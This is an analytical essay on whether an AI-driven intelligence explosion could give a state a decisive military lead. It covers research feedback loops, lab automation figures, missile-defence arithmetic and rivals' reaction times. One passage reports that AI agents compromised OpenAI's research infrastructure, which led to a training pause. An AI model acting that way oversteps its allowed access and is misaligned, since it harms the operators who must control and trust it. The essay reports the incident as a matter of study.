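In fields from farming to drug development, maintaining the same rate of progress has required more and more researchers. The estimates of r already include these diminishing returns, but they are very uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's 90 per cent credible intervals, the ranges they think are 90 per cent likely to contain the true value, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21 for the three subfields. Two of these intervals extend below 1, so the data for those subfields are compatible with progress that fades.

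The data also come from years when AI companies were rapidly adding chips, so some of the progress that looks like better software may have depended on the added chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings only small gains over older designs unless a company trains it with a lot of computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, r would be lower than the historical figures suggest.

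Other gaps in the data suggest r could be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements companies make after a model's initial training. Counting researchers also ignores how good they are, and even vast numbers of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. And economists have checked formulas of this kind against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

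The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on implausible assumptions about growth. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists his paper among what might be the strongest sceptical arguments. The wide ranges for r give him some support, because nobody has shown that r would stay above 1 for long. But the leader in a military race would not need endless acceleration. With the average values above, r would have to hold up for only eight or nine doublings.

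### Would the chips run short?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. A larger AI workforce keeps speeding up progress if the extra researchers can make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments. Otherwise, most of the workforce ends up waiting for experiments to run.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily researchers and computing power can substitute for each other, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace one with the other should respond by using far more computing power per employee, and these companies did. For each one per cent rise in pay relative to the price of computing power, they used about 2.6 per cent more computing power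 per employee, which makes the two good substitutes on this measure.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. As the models grow, each such experiment uses more computing power, and its price has risen faster than researchers' pay. They estimated researchers' ability to replace these experiments at about zero, which means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Better algorithms don't help, because they make the experiments and the largest models more efficient by the same proportion. In this case, software alone could produce an explosion only if ideas became easier to find over time, which they consider fairly implausible.

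The data cannot settle which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, a ratio that one news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs 10 per cent. An error in the assumed ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their second result could be badly wrong if it had changed a lot.

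Chan and colleagues also call the evidence on computing power mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers already use very small models to predict some results, and automated researchers might get better at making these predictions.

### What if AI can do only part of the work?

A few tasks that AI does badly could hold up the rest of the research. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a model that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose each accounts for half the computing cost. Even if AI makes the half it can improve free, the total cost only halves. Progress speeds up for a while, then depends on the algorithm that AI cannot improve.

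They expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result, such as making an existing model run faster. It may help less with new model designs, which are expensive to test. Using a mathematical model that covers both software and hardware, Davidson, Halperin and other economists found that fast enough automation can, in principle, overcome such bottlenecks. But Chan and colleagues know of no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

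### How short can each round get?

The formula for r treats improvement as continuous, but real improvements come in rounds. A major training run can take three months or more, and automated researchers have to wait for it to finish, as human researchers do.

Ord uses the term "generation time" for how long one trip around the loop takes, and shows why it matters with an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years, the speed would be infinite. That happens only because the length of each round shrinks towards zero. If every round took at least a month, there would be at most 12 rounds a year, each bringing a limited improvement, so growth could be extremely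 fast but never infinite.

An AI system can already complete some rounds of self-improvement in seconds by redesigning the software tools around it, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the model itself does not change. Companies can also keep improving a model after its initial training, or use more efficient methods to reach the same ability with less training, though nobody knows how far either approach can go.

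Ord thinks a lower limit on generation time is particularly likely. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while automation shortens each generation, then settle at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off as the systems approach some limit. (His r is a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but it passes 1 at the same point.) Such a limit would not make an explosion safe. If AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

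### How far automation had got by late 2026

Anthropic reported that AI systems wrote more than 80 per cent of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. It also estimated that AI completed 26 per cent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March.

OpenAI published similar figures in September. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every human workday by mid-August. Before June, the agents had been doing less work than the humans. The company believes it has met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

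People still did most of the steering at OpenAI, setting priorities and judging which ideas to pursue. They had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output. But AI is also improving at this kind of judgement. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on research decisions, Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the 2025 models.

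Safety problems can also interrupt the work. In July, after AI agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August, it placed new restrictions on its Astra model, but its total use of computing power hardly fell because work on other models took up about 85 per cent of what the restrictions freed.

### From busier researchers to faster progress

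Code output and agent hours measure activity, which grows faster than progress. In a survey by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, technical workers typically thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff, who knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated such gains, gave the lowest answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* contains a guess that AI would have to speed up researchers' work about fivefold to double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic had thought the necessary speed-up was much larger.

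The most direct measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

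METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmarks and method, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check much of the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

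AI progress has nearly doubled in speed before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on Epoch's own index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, about when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A doubling therefore doesn't prove that AI research is speeding itself up.

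Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the loop could already sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. They calculated that each additional point on Epoch's index would have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. To estimate the actual figure, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the required 15, and the engineers probably overestimated their gain.

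The loop was therefore probably not sustaining itself over that period, but it may be closer to doing so now, since the latest points have probably added more than the early ones. The threshold also depends on r, which Cunningham and colleagues set at 1. An r of 1.39 would put the threshold at about 11 per cent. An r of 1.9 would put it at about 8 per cent, below their estimate of the actual gain. The comparison is rough because Cunningham and colleagues measure research effort differently from Ho and Whitfill. Ord also cautions that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, since returns can rise or fall later.

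Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges METR's result to be several months ahead of the story in *AI 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.) The story's multiplier covers only algorithms, so if the rest of AI progress did not speed up, it would have to reach 3 to double the overall pace. In the story, it reaches 3 in early 2027. The comparison is weak evidence about what comes next, because nobody has observed anything like the multiplier's later jump from 4 to 25.

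### Months of what?

The 17 months in Chan and colleagues' calculation begin when AI does all of the research, which had not happened by late 2026. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Experts and forecasters were more doubtful in August 2025, when METR asked them how likely it was that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among forecasters with strong records.

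With the doubling METR measured, a three-month lead would equal only six months of progress at the old rate. At ten times today's pace, it would equal two and a half years of progress at today's rate. Aschenbrenner's claim about a lead of "mere months" holds only if the gap is at least that large. Such a gap could arise if r stays well above 1, experiments do not run short of chips, and training rounds become much shorter. Each of these is possible, but the evidence for each is weak or mixed.

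Such a gap would probably be uneven. AI systems learn fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming, mathematics and AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect those abilities to accelerate before broader ones. Feedback is slower and more expensive in biology and other fields that depend on physical experiments. A rival would therefore have reason to worry about hacking first. The evidence makes it plausible that years of AI progress could take months once AI does nearly all of the research, but it does not support the same timescale for weapons, which must also be tested, built and put into service.

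## How long would it take to turn research into usable military power?

An intelligence explosion would leave the leader with better software and better designs. How soon it could use them against a rival depends on what it has to make. There are three main routes from research to military power:

1. New software for equipment the leader already owns, mainly to interpret intelligence it has already collected or to attack an opponent's computers.
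2. Known kinds of hardware in far larger numbers, such as satellites, underwater drones and missile interceptors.
3. New kinds of weapon, which engineers cannot develop without physical experiments.

New software could be ready within weeks or months. Enough hardware for a disarming strike would probably take years, even with a lot of help from AI, and new weapons could take longer. The capabilities the leader could have soonest are also the hardest to test.

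### Intelligence already collected

Armed forces collect more satellite images, radio signals and underwater recordings than their analysts can examine. An AI system could search all of this material for traces of a submarine or a mobile launcher. Staff would have to give the system access to the archives, adapt it to each kind of sensor, check its answers against cases they already understand, and get the results to the people who choose targets. Because none of this requires manufacturing, a government that already ran AI on its classified networks could plausibly do it in weeks or months.

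However, software can only find what sensors have recorded. If a submarine never came close enough to an underwater microphone, better analysis of the recordings will not reveal it.

The attacker may also have fewer weapons to find than it seems. Pimpale points out that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrison, at known locations, so an attacker who struck by surprise in peacetime would only have to find a handful of submarines at sea. If the rival raised its alert level first, the launchers would disperse and the attacker would have to find those too.

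Even a few submarines are hard to target if the attacker has to locate all of them correctly. If software locates each submarine correctly 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it locates all five submarines in a group correctly is only 59 per cent. At 99 per cent accuracy the chance rises to 95 per cent, but the attacker would also need good evidence of that accuracy. It could test the software on its own submarines, but a rival's submarines make different noises and patrol in different ways. To check the software against the rival's submarines, it would have to send ships or aircraft to look for them, which takes time and may alert the rival.

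Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, objects more broadly in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI could help with deception as well as detection, and so increase uncertainty in war. A defender could use AI to design decoys, stage false movements and feed misleading signals to the attacker's sensors.

Geist also argues that some military problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve exactly, because the number of possibilities grows so quickly. For example, if 30 of 100 similar-looking trucks carry missiles, there are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose the 30. Instead of considering them all, an attacker can make good guesses, or hit all 100 trucks if it has enough weapons. But good guesses are less useful to an attacker that must not make a single mistake. The objection is strongest against the idea that AI will make submarines and dispersed launchers easy to find, and it hardly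 applies to silos, whose positions everyone knows.

### Cyberattacks that nobody can rehearse

Cyberattacks also need little construction. Officials and journalists have long described them as strategic weapons, yet governments have almost always used them for limited, tactical purposes. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons: attackers struggle to predict what an attack will do, complicated secrecy rules hinder them, and few people have the skills to run sophisticated attacks on a large scale.

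Sulmeyer expects AI to make cyberattacks much more useful as strategic weapons, mainly by relieving the shortage of experts. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this shortage is already easing. It found that the AI systems of April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities available to far more people, including those without special expertise, than the language models of 2025 did. In RAND's earlier study, participants got no statistically significant benefit from AI and almost never succeeded at the harder challenges.

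A leader with millions of automated experts could search for flaws in many of a rival's systems at once and write an attack for each. But a shortage of experts was only one of Sulmeyer's three constraints. Another, the difficulty of predicting an attack's effects, matters most for a disarming strike. To disable a rival's nuclear forces, an attack would have to get into systems that may have no connection to the internet, stay hidden, and work on all the important channels at nearly the same time.

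Stuxnet, the best-known cyberattack on physical machinery, had easier conditions. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel. It damaged about a thousand centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment plant before its discovery in 2010. The attackers reportedly tested it first on centrifuges of the same type. They also did not need complete success. The attack succeeded only partly, because Iran replaced the machines and continued to enrich uranium.

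An attacker cannot build an exact copy of another country's nuclear command system, which includes backup radios, written procedures and officers who may act on their own judgement. It also cannot rehearse on the real system without risking discovery. A routine update by the defender can disable a working attack, so the attacker has to keep checking its access for as long as it wants to be able to strike.

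Cyber weapons are the military capability most likely to appear within months of an intelligence explosion. They could be very useful for limited aims, such as shutting down a power grid or giving an army a few hours' advantage. In a nuclear first strike, they would more plausibly support other weapons than replace them.

### Golden Dome's timetable

Pimpale thinks the leader would need large numbers of satellites and drones to hunt submarines, thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground, and about 100,000 more in orbit. The United States now has 44 ground-based interceptors to defend its territory, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each warhead, it would have about a 96 per cent chance of stopping each one, but would run out after 11 warheads. Pimpale estimates that the leader could go from a sufficient lead in AI to a disarming capability in two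 to five years.

Golden Dome, the American missile defence programme, is the closest thing to a trial of this kind of buildup. President Trump ordered plans for it in January 2025. That May, he said it would be fully working in about three years and cost $175 billion.

The schedule has changed a lot since then. In September 2026, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described a two-stage plan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due in 2028, will mostly connect existing equipment to defend against a small nuclear power or a surprise attack on American leaders. The second, due in 2035, about ten years after the original order, will rely on new technology.

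By late 2026, Golden Dome's software was further along than the rest of the programme. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) describes the first large-scale tests, which checked the command software and the links between sensors and weapons. The space-based interceptors had not flown. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests, the first of four milestones, and flight tests will begin in 2027. Contracts to build the whole constellation would come only after those tests, if Guetlein's office judges it feasible.

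The cost is also in dispute. Guetlein puts it at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years, but for a different system, one that could do everything in Trump's order, including defence against Russia and China.

DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested $398 million of Golden Dome's 2027 funding through the regular budget and $17.1 billion through a separate one-off bill. Senate appropriators criticised this approach and proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget instead. Guetlein had warned in August that the programme was at risk if Congress could not agree on how to pay for it.

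A frightened government with far better AI might move much faster than Golden Dome, so the program does not set a minimum time for a buildup. But even its first stage, which needs little new hardware, will take about three and a half years from Trump's order if it arrives on time.

### How many interceptors does one missile need?

Space-based interceptors are satellites that ram a missile while its engines are still burning. At that point the missile is bright and easy to follow, and it has not yet released its warheads and decoys. The engines of current intercontinental missiles burn for only three to five minutes, so an interceptor must already be nearby.

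But satellites in low orbit move quickly over the ground and cannot stay above a launch site, so the defender has to fill a band of orbits to keep a few interceptors always within reach.

Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimated the size of such constellations with a method from 1990. Its main steps are simple:

**reach = interceptor speed × (burn time − release time)**

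**interceptors in orbit = missiles launched together × (area to cover ÷ area within one interceptor's reach)**

The release time is how long the defender takes to detect a launch, judge that it is a threat and fire. If four North Korean missiles have engines that burn for 100 seconds, and the release time is 30 seconds, each interceptor has 70 seconds to reach its target. At 4 kilometres a second, it can travel 280 kilometres in that time, so it can cover about 246,000 square kilometres. The constellation of orbiting interceptors must cover everything between North Korea's northern edge and the same latitude in the southern hemisphere, about 347 million square kilometres. That requires about 1,400 interceptors in orbit for each missile, or about 5,600 for all four.

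North Korea may not be able to build such a fast-burning missile yet. Stein and colleagues included it to demonstrate how much burn time matters. Reach grows in proportion to the time available, and the area within reach grows with the square of it, so a slower missile needs far fewer interceptors:

| Burn time | Time left to intercept | Reach | Interceptors in orbit for four missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
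| 100 seconds | 70 seconds | 280 km | About 5,600 |
| 190 seconds | 160 seconds | 640 km | About 1,100 |
| 289 seconds | 259 seconds | 1,036 km | About 400 |

The last row uses the burn time that American officials gave for North Korea's Hwasong-15, a liquid-fuelled missile. These numbers are probably too low, because the method assumes that interceptors reach full speed instantly. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates that defending against four Hwasong-15s would require 1,600 interceptors, even if the system fires almost automatically. That is 400 for each missile, in line with the "several hundred" that the Union of Concerned Scientists (2015) gave for a single slow missile. The figure of more than 1,600 for one Hwasong-18 is higher because that missile uses solid fuel and burns out sooner.

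Stopping missiles from China's silos would take far more interceptors. The densest of the three fields has 110 silos, and Stein and colleagues assume that the missiles burn for about 190 seconds. With the same type of interceptor and the same release time, the formula gives a constellation of roughly 27,000. Even under the most optimistic assumptions, the defender would need several thousand. These constellations allow one shot at each missile, so a defender who wanted two shots would need twice as many interceptors.

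A defence that only had to stop the missiles that survived a first strike could be smaller, but perhaps not by much. Suppose one submarine survives and fires 16 missiles from one place, each burning for 190 seconds. The attacker does not know where the submarine is, so its interceptors have to cover the whole Earth. By the same formula, it would need more than 6,000 of them.

The leader would also have to keep replacing its interceptors, because satellites in such low orbits last about five years. Maintaining Pimpale's constellation of 100,000 would mean building and launching about 20,000 a year. Putting all 100,000 in orbit within three years would take more than 33,000 a year.

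Launching the satellites could also be a bottleneck. One estimate that Stein and colleagues use implies that each satellite would weigh at least 133 kilograms before adding the booster that gives the interceptor its speed. Even without boosters, 100,000 satellites would fill about 760 Falcon 9 rockets. The American company SpaceX launched a little over 130 of these rockets in 2024. Boosters would require many more flights, while larger rockets would reduce the number. SpaceX has put more than 10,000 of its Starlink satellites in orbit, so launching satellites in these quantities is possible, but that took several years of launches, beginning in 2019.

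Better AI could help with parts of this problem by shortening the release time and improving the interceptors. In the example of the fast-burning North Korean missiles, cutting the release time from 30 seconds to 15 would reduce the constellation from about 5,600 to 3,800. But 15 seconds is too little time for a human decision, and the system might attack a peaceful space launch by mistake.

The number of interceptors the leader needs can also rise while it is building them. If a rival replaced missiles that burn for 190 seconds with ones that burn for 100, the leader would need about five times as many.

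### Could AI speed up the factories?

Some forecasters think AI would transform manufacturing soon after it transformed research. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe superintelligent systems that direct the conversion of existing factories to make robots, which then help build better factories and more robots. In their scenario, the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI acts as the central planner and the usual regulations do not apply. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million new robots a month.

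This robot economy would double in size about once a year on its own, and trade with the rest of the economy would make it grow faster. Kokotajlo and colleagues base the doubling time partly on car factories, which produce roughly their own weight in cars in less than a year. They think the doubling time could eventually fall to weeks, because plants and insects can reproduce that quickly.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, give similar figures in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and the factories can reproduce themselves about once a year. Finally, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. The last stage depends on technology that does not exist, so it matters little in a race lasting only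 a few years.

Factories around the world installed about 540,000 industrial robots in 2024, or 45,000 a month, according to the International Federation of Robotics. To reach a million a month, output would have to grow about 22-fold, which would take about four and a half years if it doubled every year. In the story, production reaches that level within months of superintelligence because AI converts existing factories, so the date depends more on how fast factories can be converted than on how fast robots can build robots.

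Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the process to the Second World War, when the United States and other countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks. They expect it to go faster this time, with superintelligence in charge. The war supports part of their case. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, a 16-fold increase, or an average of one doubling a year, without AI or robots. A determined government can therefore expand production of a weapon it prioritises as fast as Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the whole robot economy to grow.

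Individual factories took a long time to start, though. The most famous was Willow Run in Michigan, which the Ford Motor Company built to mass-produce the B-24 bomber:

| Date | Stage | Months since ground-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| April 1941 | Workers break ground | 0 |
| September 1942 | First Ford-built bomber leaves the line | 17 |
| End of 1942 | 56 bombers finished so far | 20 |
| Spring 1944 | Peak output of more than 400 a month | About 36 |

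The B-24 had first flown in 1939, and another company, Consolidated, was already making it. Ford still had to turn Consolidated's drawings into tools and instructions for a production line, while the Army Air Forces kept changing the aircraft. The plant, which people nicknamed "Will It Run?", also had trouble finding and housing enough workers.

AI could have greatly shortened some of this work. It could have converted the drawings, designed the tools, planned the line and worked out how each change affected every part. It could also have guided inexperienced workers through their tasks, as in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage. But people would still have had to pour concrete, make and install thousands of machine tools, and deliver aluminium and engines. If AI had halved the total time, Willow Run would have reached full output 18 months after ground-breaking.

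A leader could save some of that time if it already had suitable factories, or if it started building before the research was finished, as the United States did with many wartime plants. But interceptors are harder to make than wartime bombers in one respect, because they need sensors, chips and rocket motors from specialised suppliers, and a shortage of any one can delay production. Pimpale's range of two to five years is therefore a credible forecast for a successful crash programme, but two years would leave very little time for factories, flight tests and launches.

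### Cheaper does not always mean sooner

Pimpale's forecast of a tenfold fall in hardware costs does not depend on robots. Pimpale supports it with the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace:

| Type of spending | Share at the two companies |
|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% |
| Sales, finance, legal and other administration | 21–22% |
| Cost of revenues, mostly production | 31–51% |

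If AI did all the research, development and administration for free, production would still take 31 per cent of the original spending at one company and 51 per cent at the other. Total costs would fall by a factor of about three at the first company and two at the second. For costs to fall by a factor of ten, production would also have to become 68 per cent cheaper at the first and 80 per cent cheaper at the second.

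Pimpale replies that production also includes white-collar work, such as quality control and test engineering, and that the companies buy components whose prices include their suppliers' engineering and administration. His example is the star tracker, a device that tells a satellite which way it is facing. It can cost more than $100,000, although its camera sensor, housing and electronics may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price pays for development and testing, spread over a small number of sales.

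A tenfold fall would be possible if most components were like star trackers, but star trackers are a favourable example because they are small electronic devices that few customers buy. Engineering makes up less of the price of fuel, metal parts and welding. The accounts may also overstate how much the leader would save once it was making thousands of identical interceptors, because the two companies' spending includes a lot of development work on new products, and mass production already spreads that kind of cost over many units.

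Launch costs set another limit. In May 2025, analysts expected the interceptors themselves to account for most of Golden Dome's cost (Albon, 2025, *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say*). This favours Pimpale, since interceptors involve a lot of engineering. The best modern ship-launched interceptor costs about $30 million, while Stein and colleagues assumed only $1.3 million for one in space, which they consider unrealistically cheap. But at $1.3 million per interceptor, launch would be a substantial part of the total cost. At the commercial price they used, putting a 133-kilogram satellite in orbit would cost about $560,000, and more with a booster.

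A threefold fall in costs would still matter, because it would let the leader buy three times as much with the same budget.

For the decision loop, though, the time the leader saves matters more than the money. Some of the work that AI would make cheaper also causes delays. If AI prepares safety documents in a day instead of six months, the programme may finish almost six months earlier. Other savings don't shorten the schedule. A star tracker that costs a tenth as much still needs the same vibration and vacuum tests if the designers want the same confidence in it, and a $100,000 interceptor still needs a place on a rocket.

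The leader could move faster by using its savings to develop several designs at once and build a factory for each, then abandoning the ones that failed. Governments usually do this only in wartime because it is expensive, but cheap engineering would make it easier. Working in parallel shortens the wait for a working design much more than the wait for a flight test.

### Weapons that nobody has built before

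New kinds of weapon depend even more on physical tests, because engineers do not yet know what will work. Pimpale accepts that even infinitely capable AI would at some point stop speeding up weapons research, because the people running the experiments could not deliver results any faster. He describes this as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If AI does its part instantly, the rule becomes:

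**greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the time that AI cannot shorten**

A ten-year programme might spend six years on design, analysis and paperwork and four on building and testing prototypes. If AI cut the six years to nothing, the programme would still take four years, making it 2.5 times as fast. To finish in one year, the leader would also have to do the physical work four times as fast.

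AI could speed up testing by choosing more informative experiments, running many of them at once and simulating others. But engineers often need the result of one test before they can design the next, and simulations need real-world data. The United States has maintained its nuclear weapons without explosive tests since 1992, with the help of some of the world's most powerful computers, but it already had data from more than 1,000 tests, which it would not have for a new weapon.

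Laser weapons show how hard it can be to turn research into usable military power. In theory, a laser beam could reach missiles at the speed of light and disable them without using up interceptors. The US Navy has put a 60-kilowatt laser on some destroyers, but according to the American Physical Society study, it can destroy only relatively soft targets, such as rubber dinghies, at short range. Even against a drone, a laser has to stay focused for several seconds. Water vapour, dust and turbulence spread the beam, and many modern destroyers do not have enough spare electricity for a 60-kilowatt laser.

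The study reports wide agreement that no laser will be able to disable intercontinental missiles during launch within 15 years, or by about 2040. Golden Dome's second stage includes directed-energy weapons, which include lasers, by 2035, though these may be for easier targets. Automated research could make the 15-year forecast too pessimistic by speeding up some of the work of designing better optics and power supplies. But a navy would still have to build each new version, install it and test it in bad weather.

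The physicists are almost as doubtful about older methods. The United States has worked on missile defence for more than 65 years and spent about $400 billion on it, but they conclude that no system has yet proved effective against realistic attacks by intercontinental missiles. One reason is that defenders still cannot reliably tell warheads from decoys in space. This looks like a software problem, and AI may well improve on present methods, but the defender can test its software only against decoys it knows about or can imagine. It might not encounter the rival's best decoys until a war.

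The atomic bomb is the most encouraging precedent for the leader. The US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945, so a new weapon took about three years. The main scientific discovery, nuclear fission, had come in 1938. Most of the project's money went into building and running the enormous plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and much less into designing the bombs. Faster thinking might have avoided some false starts and would have improved the plants, but workers would still have had to build them.

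The first nuclear test did not give the United States a usable arsenal either. The country used two bombs against Japan in August 1945 and, according to declassified government figures, had only nine at the end of 1946 and 13 at the end of 1947. The stockpile grew to about 170 by 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

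## How long would a rival take to notice, decide and respond?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Five months later, in one of the quicker major decisions of the Cold War, President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb, though the United States needed almost three more years to explode one. The claim that rivals need years to react applies to developing a new weapon. Noticing a threat and deciding what to do about it can take much less time, and a nuclear-armed state can do a lot to protect itself with the weapons it already has.

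### What would give the leader away?

Large military projects are hard to hide. Other countries can track satellites with telescopes and radar, so a rival would see a constellation of orbiting interceptors grow launch by launch. It could also see factories, shipyards and flight tests. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that satellites could easily observe a giant government AI project in the desert. Since a missile shield would take the leader years to build, the rival would have years of warning.

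Better analysis of intelligence the leader already has would leave far fewer traces. Advances in intelligence also went largely unnoticed in the 1950s, according to Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*. American intelligence had begun locating Soviet military sites before the 1949 test, partly by questioning people who had returned from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, eventually more than 300,000 of them. Yet most strategists at RAND, then the main centre of American thinking about nuclear war, assumed that the United States could not find Soviet bomber bases. Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew, complained in 1960 that RAND had more than once looked like "a set of babes in the woods". If American experts could miss such an improvement in their own country's intelligence, a foreign government could miss one too.

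A rival may also have a weakness that only its opponent knows about. Long and Green cite a report that American eavesdroppers once found a flaw that would have let the United States block the Soviet high command's orders to its nuclear forces. The Soviets apparently fixed the flaw later, but until then they were in more danger than they probably realised.

Rivals can track AI research more easily than secret intelligence work, although satellite images cannot reveal a better algorithm. Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival could spy on most AI companies by exploiting one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone. Some evidence is also public, such as METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

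Oscar Delaney's paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, argues that China would probably notice an American intelligence explosion in time. An extremely fast explosion could catch China unprepared, while a very slow one might never put the United States far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. If the explosion took months to years, China would have time to see the trend, and American companies probably could not keep Chinese spies out.

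But Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also gives reasons for doubt. A large algorithmic breakthrough could surprise China, although steady progress so far makes this less likely. Influential people in China also seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might be concentrating on other designs when the American ones succeed. Finally, spies can report what a technology does today, but they cannot reliably learn what it will do next.

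Forecasting is the most serious of these problems for the rival. Even if China had every chart from an American laboratory, it would not know whether its submarines would still be safe in 18 months, because the Americans would not know either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so governments are likely to disagree about the balance of power. Officials have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. A rival could therefore notice faster AI progress within weeks but take much longer to believe that its nuclear forces were in danger.

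### Four reactions, with dates

Governments have reacted to new strategic threats at very different speeds. The table shows the time each of four reactions took, starting from the event that prompted it or that leaders later gave as the reason.

| Reaction | What prompted it | Decision | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American hydrogen bomb | Soviet atomic test, 29 August 1949 | 31 January 1950 | First test, 1 November 1952 | 3 years 2 months |
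| Faster Polaris programme | Launch of Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | By about the end of 1957 | First armed patrol, 15 November 1960 | 3 years 1 month |
| New Soviet missile submarines | American tracking, especially from the late 1960s | No clear date | Longer-range boats in the 1970s; much quieter submarines by the 1980s | Several years to more than a decade |
| Russia's Avangard glider | US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, June 2002 | No clear date | First regiment on duty, 27 December 2019 | 17 years 6 months |

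In the hydrogen bomb case, the United States noticed the Soviet test within days. An American aircraft collected radioactive air on 3 September 1949, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* (2009) describes the dispute that followed over whether to build a hydrogen bomb. A committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer unanimously opposed it, as did three of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission. On 31 January 1950, Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one. They said yes, and he announced his decision to go ahead the same day in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950).

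The hydrogen device the United States exploded in 1952 was much too heavy to use as a weapon, and usable bombs followed in 1954. So even a determined government took more than four years to get from the decision to a weapon it could deliver.

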